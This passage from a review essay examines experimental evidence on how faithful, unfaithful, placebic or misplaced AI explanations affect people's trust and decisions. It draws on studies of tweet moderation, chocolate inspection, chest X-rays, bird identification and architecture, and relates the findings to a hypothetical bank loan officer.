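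Fok and Weld limit this argument to explanations used to make a single decision. They accept that faithful explanations can teach people over time what a system is good at, and can help developers find faults in a model. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank's model uses postcodes also needs a faithful answer. Part of the disagreement with Rudin therefore disappears once we specify who is reading the explanation and why.

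### Asking for a first judgement

If the problem is that people don't think hard enough about the advice, a designer can change when the advice appears instead of changing the explanation. *Cognitive forcing* designs try to make people think before they accept a recommendation. The system may delay its advice, show it only on request, or ask for the person's own answer first.

Buçinca and colleagues compared such designs with ordinary explanations in 2021 and found that the designs reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that people also followed correct advice less often with these designs, and that they performed best with the ones they liked and trusted least. A bank that chose its software by asking officers which version they liked might therefore reject the one that helped them most.

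Other results are mixed. Spillner and colleagues describe a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed less often with an AI when they had to give their own reading first, and another in which a first judgement improved performance. But in their own experiment with student records, making a first judgement increased over-reliance. They speculate that participants who had already spent time on a case became more open to the AI's suggestion. Someone who has struggled with a case and is still unsure may be glad to let the system decide.

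Participants who gave a first judgement also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes for the whole study against 13.8 for the others, or about ten seconds more for each of the 15 students. Forming an independent opinion on a loan application takes much longer than reading a short table about a student, so an officer with sixty files a day would lose more than the ten minutes this rate implies. Spillner and colleagues propose asking for a first judgement only when the AI's confidence is low. This would save time but leave people unprotected when the AI is confident and wrong.

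### Adapting explanations to trust

Another approach is to vary the explanation with the user's trust. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose patients and laypeople answer science questions. On each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, made a final decision, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Doctors' trust in the AI at the start of a problem strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis. When they disagreed with the AI at first, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

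Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was 4 or below, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. In one experiment, 60 people answered science questions with advice from a language model, and half received these adaptive explanations. The figures below cover only problems where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

| Measure | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
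|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice followed, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Showing the same kind of explanation every time worked less well. Giving the doctors supporting reasons in every case made their diagnoses less accurate. A forced ten-second pause with no extra information also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so part of the benefit of the counter-arguments may have come from slowing people down.

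These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations must be faithful to be useful. In most of the experiments, the "AI" was a program that randomly gave right or wrong answers at set rates, and a language model wrote the reasons separately. The reasons could not be faithful because the program did no reasoning, yet they improved decisions when they appeared at the right time.

The method would be difficult to use in a bank. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which few officers would tolerate for long, and the best estimate of trust from their behaviour had a correlation of only 0.51 with those ratings. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a loan is repaid. Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. The method also raises an ethical problem, because two officers with the same file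 would see different reasons, chosen to steer each of them in a particular direction. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such methods to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

### Decisions that nobody can check cheaply

The main objection to judging explanations by whether they allow checking is that many important decisions can't be checked with reasonable effort. Documents and interviews can't prove that an applicant will repay a loan or that a defendant won't reoffend. Some of what decides the outcome, such as an illness or a factory closing, hasn't happened yet. Fok and Weld accept this, and say that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. If they are right, explanations will rarely improve individual decisions of the kind for which regulators most want them.

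Their partial answer is that an explanation can help even if it lets people verify only part of the advice. A program that draws 90% of the route through a maze still saves most of the work. The loan officer can verify an applicant's debts and the starting date of the job, even though she can't verify that the applicant will default. A radiologist who sees that a model based its diagnosis of lung cancer on a mark outside the lung has good reason to doubt it. But this saves less work than it seems to, because someone who rejects the advice still has to make the decision from scratch. The hospital trial also suggests that even experts may not act on this kind of fault.

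When checking the advice takes too much effort, Fok and Weld's account of reliance suggests that people go by the system's record instead. Experienced photographers let a camera set the exposure but take over in snow, where they know it tends to fail. They don't need to know how the camera calculated a particular setting. A loan officer could do the same if the bank told her that the system was reliable for salaried applicants and poor for the self-employed. To find that out, the bank would have to lend to applicants in each group, including some the system would have refused, and see whether they repaid.

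## Whether people notice a wrong explanation

An officer who goes by the system's record may pay little attention to its explanations. The argument from lost trust depends on her paying attention and being able to tell a bad explanation from a good one. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same advice with explanations of different quality and comparing how much they trust the system. Bad explanations lowered trust in some of these experiments, but in others people accepted reasons that were empty or made up.

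### Random highlights

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to imagine moderating a company's social media page. Participants marked 15 tweets as offensive or not, then marked a second set with a classifier's verdicts on the screen. The researchers described the second set as "very similar", but it contained the same 15 tweets, so they could see where each person had changed an answer.

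One classifier was right 97% of the time, another 76%, and a third, which the researchers had trained on reversed labels, only 3%. Some participants saw only the verdicts. Others also saw about four words highlighted in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the classifier (faithful highlights) or random words. To check faithfulness, the researchers deleted all the other words and reran the classifiers. The verdict stayed the same for at least 97% of tweets with the faithful highlights and for 72% to 77% with the random ones.

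The results come from 286 people, about 32 for each version. The behavioural measure is how often people switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one when they had the chance.

| Classifier's accuracy | Measure | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Stated trust (out of 5) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 97% | Right answers given up | 36% | 17% | 6% |
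| 76% | Stated trust (out of 5) | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 76% | Right answers given up | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 3% | Stated trust (out of 5) | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3% | Right answers given up | 7% | 7% | 9% |

Random highlights led to less stated trust than faithful ones only with the 76% classifier. The difference was 0.4 points, which is large given that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5. With the 97% classifier, random and faithful highlights led to the same trust, and both led to less trust than no highlights. People distrusted the 3% classifier whatever they saw. Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, since people trusted every version of a more accurate classifier more than any version of a less accurate one.

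Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the 76% classifier's three or four mistakes made people more watchful, and that senseless highlights then gave them a second reason to doubt it. They also suggest that faithful highlights might reduce trust because the 97% classifier relies on statistical patterns, and the words it picks out can disappoint people who expect it to reason as they do.

People who saw faithful highlights with the best classifier said they trusted it less than people who saw none, yet they gave up right answers for its wrong ones more often (36% compared with 6%). Those percentages represent only about eleven people and two people, because the classifier was right 97% of the time and gave each participant at most one chance to make this mistake. With the 76% classifier, the drop in stated trust didn't show up in how often people gave up right answers for wrong ones. People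 who saw random highlights were less willing to let that classifier correct them, though, switching from a wrong answer to its right one in 19% of cases, compared with 27% for faithful highlights and 33% for none.

Papenmeier, Kern, Englebienne and Seifert ran a larger study, *It's Complicated* (2022), with 959 people and again with three classifiers and three types of explanation. As before, the effect of explanations on trust depended on the classifier's accuracy, and people's stated trust diverged from their behaviour. The divergence in 2019 is therefore unlikely to have been just an accident of small groups.

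### Explanations that belong to another question

The experiment that best supports the argument from lost trust used cooking videos. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, had people answer questions such as whether someone in a video had cut an orange on a plate. A system also gave an answer, which was right for 16 of the 20 questions. Its explanation marked the relevant stretches of the video and listed the actions, objects and places it had detected there. Of three groups of about 40 people each, one saw these explanations, another saw explanations the system had produced for other questions, and the third saw only the answers.

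People given wrong explanations agreed with the system less often than people given none, although the system's answers were the same. They also worked faster and made more errors. Nourani and colleagues conclude that these people had lost trust in the system and were quick to reject its answers, including the right ones.

But people might have behaved the same way without noticing anything wrong. Someone who believed the explanation would jump to the marked stretch of video, see no orange there, and quickly answer "no", although the system had correctly answered "yes". She would disagree with the system's answer because she trusted its explanation.

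Two other results fit this reading. When participants later estimated the system's accuracy, the groups didn't clearly differ, which is odd if one of them had come to distrust it. Participants also rated the wrong explanations as helpful less often than the right ones, but the difference was barely statistically significant, even though the wrong explanations were for a different question altogether. On the other hand, participants learned the correct answer after every question, so they had 20 opportunities to discover that the marked stretches were no use, though it's not possible to tell from the experiment how many did.

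Nourani and colleagues summarise an earlier study by the same group that did find an effect on beliefs about the system. Participants watched a supposed AI classify images and saw explanations that either made sense to people or deliberately did not. Those who saw the senseless explanations underestimated the system's accuracy compared with both those who saw sensible ones and those who saw none.

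### Reasons that nobody questions

Malin Eiband and colleagues tested explanations with no content in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used a prototype that recommended meals with real reasons, empty reasons or none. People given empty reasons reported about as much trust as those given real ones, although the groups were too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

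The idea came from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 94% when told the person was in a rush, and 93% when told "because I have to make copies", which adds no information. When the person had twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than none, but the real one still helped. People seem to examine a reason more closely when they have more to lose by accepting it. A loan officer who must answer for bad loans may therefore be harder to satisfy than a volunteer choosing a meal in a laboratory.

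A misleading explanation can also fool people with relevant training. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and showed law students different explanations of it. Some explanations closely matched the model's decisions but mentioned only acceptable factors that were correlated with race and gender. Students who saw these were much more willing to trust the model than students whose explanations revealed that it used race and gender. The students had no way to discover the omission. Rudin's COMPAS example suggests that a bank could accidentally mislead its officers in a similar way.

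Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, chose tasks that laypeople can hardly judge. The 162 participants used short lists of measurements to predict whether someone had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. The "AI" guessed at random and was right half the time. For one group, a second program searched past cases for a fact that fitted the guess. It might report that 86.36% of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke. Such statements were correct but had nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer.

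These explanations roughly doubled the odds that people who had first disagreed with the AI would switch to its answer, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 4.56. Among people with no confidence in their first answer, about 87% switched with an explanation and 71% without. Participants also reported more trust. The experiment shows that people trust the AI more with a false explanation than with none. Sadeghi and colleagues didn't test genuine explanations, so they couldn't tell whether people trust false ones as much.

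Invented reasons had a less consistent effect in an experiment about the Eurovision Song Contest. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether old entries had finished first or last, then showed them the answers of an AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also saw a reason for each answer, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. People who saw these reasons reported more trust in the AI, but 7 of 40 changed an answer to match the AI's at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw no reasons. Chance could easily account for both differences, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

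Participants knew that the AI had only each song's artist, country and lyrics, yet some of its explanations included praise for the singer's delivery or the tempo. None of the 23 people who commented on the explanations mentioned this discrepancy, and most called the explanations plausible. One person did notice that the explanations for different songs contradicted one another.

People may miss a fault even when they have something to check the explanation against. In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues showed 30 people feature attributions for predictions of students' grades. Some attributions matched the true importance of the inputs and others were far from it. The researchers asked participants to use the true ranking of the inputs as well as the explanation, but participants reported no clear difference in trust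 between the accurate and inaccurate attributions.

Wang and colleagues also varied how much the attributions changed after a small change in a student's data. People didn't report less trust when the attributions changed a lot, but they made appropriate decisions more often when the attributions stayed stable. This counts slightly against the idea, suggested by the dairy experiments, that inconsistent explanations are especially damaging to trust. The evidence is weak because each person did only four of these tasks.

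### Reacting to implausibility

A loan officer can't see directly whether an explanation is faithful. If the screen shows an applicant's debts as the reason, she can judge only whether debts are a believable reason and whether the applicant has them.

A faithful explanation can make people trust a system less. In an experiment that Sadeghi and colleagues cite, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) showed 27 students a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten trusted it at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The loss of trust was justified because the classifier would misclassify a husky in the snow.

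Faithful explanations of language models can be even stranger. Shi Feng and colleagues (2018) kept removing words from a model's input as long as its answer stayed the same. One model was asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on, and it gave the same answer when only the word "did" was left of the question. Nourani and colleagues report that people found such shortened texts senseless and did worse at the task when working from them.

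Suppose the bank's model has learned that people who apply for loans in the middle of the night default more often. An exact explanation of a refusal might cite an application sent at 2:40 a.m., and the officer might well conclude that the system is absurd. She would probably accept an explanation that cited the applicant's debts instead. But the hour may be a good predictor of default, in which case the exact explanation would make her trust the system less than it deserves.

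This is a serious problem for the argument that explanations should be exact because errors drive users away. If the bank only wanted to keep its officers' trust, it would do better to show them reasons that sound right than reasons that are exact. The argument supports exactness only where users find the model's real reasons sensible. Where those reasons seem odd, showing them needs another justification, such as the applicant's right to the truth or the need to find faults in the model.

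### When an error becomes visible

Sadeghi and colleagues think much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how easily people can tell whether an output is right. People who can tell for themselves go by the system's performance and have little use for its explanation, while those who can't look for other signs of quality, such as a persuasive explanation.

This fits the contrast between the cooking videos, which anyone can check, and the predictions about strokes and drinking water. The random highlights fit less neatly, because they lowered trust in the 76% classifier even though anyone can judge whether a tweet is offensive. Sadeghi and colleagues also tested only difficult tasks, so their account rests on comparisons between experiments that differed in many other ways.

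People are probably also more likely to notice a wrong explanation if it clashes with common sense. They can find it odd that a classifier highlighted "the" and "on" in an offensive tweet without knowing how the classifier works. The statement about similar stroke patients, by contrast, is the sort of reason a doctor might give. However, common sense is unreliable on unfamiliar subjects, and people may excuse an odd reason if they think a machine can detect patterns that they can't.

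The results for the three tweet classifiers suggest that people also look harder at the explanation when they can see mistakes in the advice. If so, the loan officer would be most likely to notice bad reasons from a system whose errors she could already see. A system whose advice looked sound could give her bad reasons for a long time without losing her trust. The argument from lost trust would then be weakest for accurate systems, where unjustified distrust would do the most harm.

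People may not notice a wrong explanation even when it contradicts other information on the same screen. Hunsicker and colleagues expected their faulty charts, such as the one that counted English skills against a fluent speaker, to make the wrong scores more surprising, but the charts had no such effect.

One likely reason is that many people barely read explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports the unexpected finding that participants in an online study often spent little time on the explanations and didn't always consider them in detail. An officer who skips the explanation can't lose trust over an error in it, but she also can't use it to catch bad advice.

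The experiments that deliberately compared better and worse explanations are now fairly old. Those by Papenmeier, Nourani, Eiband, Lakkaraju and their colleagues date from 2019 to 2022, and even the experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues predates 2025. More recent studies give little reason to think people have become better at noticing faults. Hunsicker and colleagues published in 2026 but collected their data in 2022.

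Spillner and colleagues' 2026 experiment with student records had a different purpose, but its explanations were unfaithful in the strict sense, because the researchers had fixed the advice in advance and a simple program chose facts to fit it. These explanations raised stated trust only among people who had given their own answer first. Everyone saw either this kind of explanation or none, so the result can't show whether a faithful one would have done better.

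### Separating faithfulness from plausibility

To find out what people notice, researchers would have to vary faithfulness and plausibility independently. They could build two small, equally accurate loan models, one using sensible inputs such as income and debts and the other using odd ones such as the hour of the application. Four groups of loan officers would each work with one model and see either its real reasons or reasons taken from the other model, so that the groups covered every combination of faithfulness and plausibility.

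The officers would need to review many files, because they could detect an unfaithful explanation only by comparing cases. For example, the screen might show debts as the reason for one refusal, and the system might then approve a similar applicant with the same debts. After each file, the officers would rate their trust and say whether they believed the explanation gave the model's real reasons. Most existing experiments infer what people noticed from a change in trust or agreement, which is why the results for the cooking videos are hard to interpret. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points in stated trust, half the drop that random highlights caused, would take about 100 officers in each group, roughly three times as many as Papenmeier and colleagues had in 2019.

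If trust depended only on how plausible an explanation seemed, and officers did no better than chance at telling real reasons from borrowed ones, the risk of losing trust would give designers no reason to make explanations exact. If officers learned to tell the two apart after a few hundred files, and then began to reject correct advice, that risk would be a reason to give exact explanations to people who use a system every day. It would still not be a reason to give them to an applicant who reads a single explanation of a refusal.

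## How wrong explanations affect people's decisions

A wrong explanation can change a person's decision even if they never realise it is wrong. To measure this, researchers have to vary errors in the explanation separately from errors in the advice, so that people sometimes see right advice with a wrong reason. Besides the studies of tweets and cooking videos, several experiments published since 2023 have done this. In most of them, a wrong explanation made people more likely to reject right advice. But a poor explanation could also keep people from following wrong advice that a good explanation could mislead them into accepting.

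### Highlights in the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) describes an experiment that simulated an inspector's job in a chocolate factory. Participants saw images of moulds, each holding 81 chocolate bars, and had five seconds per image to decide whether one of the bars had a fault. Before each image, they saw a message saying whether an AI had found one. In one part of the experiment they saw only this message, and in another a red box also marked the supposed fault.

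The AI was a simulation, so the researchers could control when and how it erred. In some images it correctly reported a fault, but the box surrounded an intact bar while the real fault was elsewhere in the mould. Each of the two experiments had 30 participants. The first used six kinds of fault, some easy to see, and the second used only fractures, which were the hardest to spot. The table gives the percentage of wrong decisions.

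| What the AI did | First experiment, no boxes | First experiment, boxes | Second experiment, no boxes | Second experiment, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a real fault, box in the right place | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a real fault, box in the wrong place | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault, so no box | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault in an intact mould | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
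| Rightly reported no fault | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Boxes in the right place prevented most errors. When the boxes were in the wrong place, participants in the second experiment judged more than half of the faulty moulds to be intact, even though the AI had correctly reported a fault.

Müller and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes. When the box was in the wrong place, people spent less time looking at the rest of the mould than they did without boxes: 0.7 seconds compared with 1.2 in the first experiment, and 1.6 compared with 2.6 in the second. They therefore looked at the real fault less often: in 75.5% of these images compared with 85.8% in the first experiment, and in 53.6% compared with 74.9% in the second. The 21-point drop in the second experiment is nearly as large as the 25-point rise in errors,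 so most of the extra errors probably came from people not finding the fault rather than seeing it and misjudging it.

Participants seem to have reasoned that if the marked bar was intact, the AI must have been wrong about the mould. This was correct when the AI had reported a fault in an intact mould, and it made those decisions faster. But a box around an intact bar could mean either that the AI had raised a false alarm or that it had marked the wrong place. In these experiments the two happened equally often, so there was an even chance of a fault elsewhere, and the sensible response was to keep searching. Participants didn't know these odds because they hadn't been told how accurate the AI or the boxes were. Müller and colleagues suggest that participants may not have realised that a right decision can come with a wrong explanation, or that they may have found a full search too much effort.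 Very few gave up searching altogether, but most searched somewhat less than they would have without the box.

The loan officer could make the same mistake. Suppose the system rightly recommends refusing an applicant because of an unpaid debt, but gives the applicant's job as the reason. The officer checks the job, finds nothing wrong, and approves the loan. She would have done better to follow the advice without reading the explanation, as would the inspectors who saw misplaced boxes.

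This is the clearest evidence so far for part of the argument from lost trust, since people saw an error in an explanation, rejected correct advice because of it, and made worse decisions. But they didn't reject the system as a whole. Each participant in the second experiment saw 100 boxes, 30 of which surrounded an intact bar, yet when the box marked a real fault, participants made the wrong decision only 1.9% of the time. They could see the fault inside the box, so they didn't need to trust the system to accept its advice. An officer who can't check the advice so easily might react more strongly to the same rate of error.

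When the AI correctly reported a fault but put the box in the wrong place, the wrong explanation more or less cancelled the value of the warning. In the second experiment, with the boxes switched on, people overlooked 54.1% of the faults that the AI had reported with a misplaced box and 50.9% of those it had missed. Müller and colleagues describe a similar result from breast-cancer screening, where marks on healthy tissue led readers to clear patients who had cancer elsewhere in the image.

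### How many misplaced highlights are too many

Since correct boxes help and misplaced ones hurt, there must be some rate of misplacement at which boxes stop being worthwhile. Consider only the faults that the AI rightly reports, and let q be the share of them with a misplaced box. In the first experiment, a correct box lowered the error rate by 14.3 percentage points and a misplaced one raised it by 10.2. The average change in the error rate is therefore

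10.2q − 14.3(1 − q)

which is zero when q = 14.3 / (14.3 + 10.2), or about 58%. In the second experiment the benefit was 30.8 points and the harm 24.8, so the break-even is 30.8 / (30.8 + 24.8), or about 55%. On these figures, boxes would still help on average if half of them were in the wrong place.

The actual share in both experiments was about 18%, well below the break-even share. Boxes lowered the error rate on faults the AI reported correctly by about 10 percentage points in the first experiment and 21 in the second. Over all images, including those the AI got wrong, the error rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. People also decided faster.

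The calculation assumes that people would treat a box the same way however often the boxes were wrong, but they might not. If half the boxes were misplaced, inspectors would probably learn that an empty box doesn't mean an intact mould, which would reduce the harm. They might also stop paying attention to the boxes, which would reduce the benefit. Either change could be larger, so the break-even could be higher or lower than 55%.

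Other features of the task may have made boxes look better than they would in practice. Two-thirds of the moulds had a fault, far more than in most factories. The chocolate also had no harmless marks that a person could mistake for a fault. On an X-ray or a luggage scan, a box around a harmless shadow may make it look suspicious, so false alarms could cause errors too.

Even so, a break-even error rate above 50% means that explanations don't have to be exact to be useful, and that those that are wrong one time in ten are not necessarily worse than none. If a program can estimate how likely each box is to be in the right place, the same figures imply that it should show the box when that chance is above roughly 45% and otherwise give only the advice.

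However, averages can hide a serious problem. If the boxes are wrong mainly on one kind of fault, the inspector will miss that kind repeatedly, even though her overall record has improved. Random errors would instead spread her extra mistakes over all kinds of fault. A bank whose explanations were usually right but often wrong for self-employed applicants would have a similar problem.

### True statements in support of wrong advice

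In the chocolate factory, a correct explanation always came with correct advice. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the advice is wrong but much of the explanation is true. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was present. The AI's suggestion was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a text explanation, and 20 with both.

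Three experienced radiologists had rated each explanation's correctness on a seven-point scale. They judged whether its content was medically true of the image, so the ratings measure factual correctness, not faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues then labeled the better half of the explanations good and the other half poor, which gives four combinations.

| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
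| Wrong advice | Revealing: its errors can help the clinician reject the advice | Misleading: its true statements make the wrong advice look sound |
| Right advice | Confusing: its errors can make the clinician doubt the advice | Convincing: it gives the clinician good grounds to accept the advice |

An explanation for a wrong diagnosis can be good, because an X-ray can contain features that fit a diagnosis even though the patient has something else. When the advice was wrong, the radiologists rated how well the explanation picked out real features of the image that would be relevant to the suggested diagnosis. In one case the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, and the radiologists rated its explanations highly.

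Across all the X-rays, no kind of explanation made clinicians clearly more or less accurate. Effects appeared only when Kayser and colleagues separated the cases by whether the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. When the two didn't match (the misleading and confusing cases), heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Heatmaps with text lowered it by 3.9 points, though that result could more easily be chance. When the two did match, heatmaps with text raised accuracy. The paper reports this gain as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another.

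Text alone, by contrast, made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. When wrong advice came with a good text explanation, clinicians agreed with it about 10 percentage points more often than when they saw no explanation. When right advice came with a poor explanation, they did better with text than with a heatmap because they tended to accept the advice despite the explanation's errors. Participants liked text best and heatmaps least, even though text protected them least against wrong advice.

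The researchers compared many combinations, and some of these effects were no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The gain from matching heatmaps and text remained significant. The study also took place online, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

If the finding holds, making explanations more accurate won't always improve decisions. Clinicians benefited when the explanations were sound for correct advice and nonsensical for wrong advice. A poor heatmap beside a wrong diagnosis is a useful warning, and replacing it with true but selective facts would remove that warning. Participants' ratings support this, since among clinicians who had correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, those who saw a less accurate heatmap rated it more useful.

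This gives designers a reason, apart from keeping users' trust, to prefer faithful explanations. If a model reaches a wrong answer for a bad reason, a faithful explanation will show that reason. A separate program that looks for true facts to support whatever the model concluded will make right and wrong advice look equally well supported. The benefit of faithful explanations is limited, since a model can also be wrong for a sensible reason, and clinicians in the hospital trial did not act on heatmaps that showed the model's bad reasons.

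### Experts and novices

Whether a person benefits from the warning in a bad explanation should depend on how much they know. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this on bird identification with 136 people, whom a short test divided into 83 experts and 53 novices. For each of 12 photographs, participants named the species, saw an AI's answer with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six. In each set of six, three explanations were correct and three were not.

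Some participants saw a sentence describing the bird, such as its yellow belly and black stripes. Others saw the three most similar photographs from the AI's collection. An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if that species was wrong. A wrong sentence mentioned at least one feature that the named species doesn't have, and a wrong set of photographs included at least two of other species.

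When the explanations were photographs, wrong answers from the AI misled experts more often if the explanation was correct. Experts who had first identified the bird correctly kept their answer 57% of the time when the AI's wrong answer came with a wrong explanation, but only 29% of the time when it came with a correct one. Three photographs of the species the AI had named apparently looked like strong confirmation, while photographs of several different birds suggested that the AI was unsure.

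When experts' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they also switched to the AI's answer 16 percentage points less often if the photographs were wrong, although this difference is less certain (p = .10). A wrong explanation thus made experts more sceptical of all advice, which helped them when the advice was wrong but also led them to reject correct advice.

The net effect of wrong explanations depends on how accurate the person and the system are. In the earlier loan example, only the system is right in 24 of 100 applications and only the officer is right in 14. If wrong explanations changed her behaviour as much as they changed the experts', she would lose about four right decisions by rejecting good advice (16% of 24) and save about four by rejecting bad advice (28% of 14), so her accuracy would barely change. Wrong explanations do more harm when the advice is better. If the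 system were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, she would still lose about four right decisions but save only two.

Novices depended on the AI much more than experts did. On their own they identified only 6% to 8% of the birds, so they rarely had a right answer to keep when the AI's advice was wrong. When the advice was right, novices accepted it 26 percentage points less often if the photographs explaining it were wrong. Their final accuracy was 49.3% on birds with correct photographs, almost the same as the AI's 50%, and 36.7% on birds with wrong ones. The gap was smaller when the explanations were sentences, at 48.8% with correct sentences and 42.9% with wrong ones. Experts who worked with the AI did better than the AI alone, whether the explanations were correct or wrong.

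Wrong written explanations had little effect on whether experts or novices accepted advice, and the differences were well within what chance could produce. One likely reason is that a reader has to know the species to notice that a sentence wrongly gives it a grey head, whereas anyone can see that a photograph shows a different bird. Morrison and colleagues also varied how assertively they worded the explanations, from "might be" to "definitely", and found no effect on reliance.

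In a follow-up, *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from the same 136 people and added a questionnaire on whether they preferred information as words or pictures. Among those who saw sentences, people who preferred words were right 63.5% of the time when the sentence was correct and 51.0% when it was wrong. For people who preferred pictures, the figures were 50.0% and 44.1%. People who rely on text may plausibly suffer most when the text is wrong, but the percentages suggest groups of only about 15 people, and in the main statistical analysis this preference didn't clearly change the effect of a wrong explanation. That analysis also found no clear effect of explanations' correctness on overall accuracy, as would be expected if the extra scepticism helped about as often as it hurt.

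An experiment with logic puzzles also suggests that wrong explanations harm weaker performers more. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 19 puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence, who saw answers and explanations in an imitation of ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were right, but six of those came with misleading explanations. In one puzzle, students had to find the word that didn't belong. The system correctly chose "flowers", but said that the other words were all colours, when they were all names of flowers.

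Students solved fewer puzzles when a right answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a correct one (p < .001). The drop was larger for the weakest quarter of students than for the strongest (p = .04). The students' confidence in their answers didn't clearly differ between the two kinds of explanation, and Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the students hadn't realised the explanations were misleading.

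If so, it is unclear why the students rejected right answers. They may have found the explanation odd and so distrusted the answer. Or they may have believed the explanation and reasoned from it to a different answer. For example, someone who accepted that the other words were colours might have looked for one that wasn't. The experiment can't distinguish this excess of trust from the loss of trust in the first case, and the two call for different remedies. The misleading explanations also belonged to different puzzles from the correct ones, so harder puzzles may explain some of the difference. With only five or six students in each quarter, the comparison of weak and strong students is only suggestive.

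### What people learn from wrong explanations

People also use explanations to learn how to do a task. A trainee loan officer who reads a system's reasons every day will come to believe that those reasons matter, and she may act on that belief when the system is switched off. An error in an explanation that did no harm at the time could cause bad decisions later.

In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in 160 people who learned to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture apart. Participants first classified six buildings alone, then twelve more with one of four kinds of support, and finally another six alone. The AI's advice was always right. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and for one group the researchers had it write explanations that didn't fit the style named. For example, it described Art Deco features in a building correctly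 called Art Nouveau. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

| Support during the task | Accuracy with support | Later accuracy alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |

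While they had support, people with wrong explanations were less accurate than people with correct ones (p = .021). The advice was always right, so every mistake was a rejection of it. Wrong explanations led to almost twice as many rejections as correct ones (14.0% versus 7.5%). But people who saw no explanation rejected 12.1% of the advice, which is not clearly different from the rate with wrong explanations. It is therefore uncertain whether wrong explanations did harm here or only failed to give the benefit of correct ones.

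The later test matters more, but its evidence is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. Spitzer and colleagues write that wrong explanations "significantly impair humans". The group that had seen wrong explanations scored 9.2 points lower than the group that had seen correct ones, but the corrected p-value was .085. That is significant only because the study used a threshold of .1 instead of the usual .05. On a test of six buildings, 9.2 points is about half a building fewer correct per person. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 1.

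Other comparisons weaken the claim further. People who had seen wrong explanations later did about as well on their own as people who had seen only the advice, and better than people who had worked without any AI. They had evidently learned something, perhaps by comparing the buildings with the correct labels and paying little attention to the explanations. Spitzer and colleagues also found no clear difference between the groups given wrong and correct explanations in how much they had improved since the first test (p = .97).

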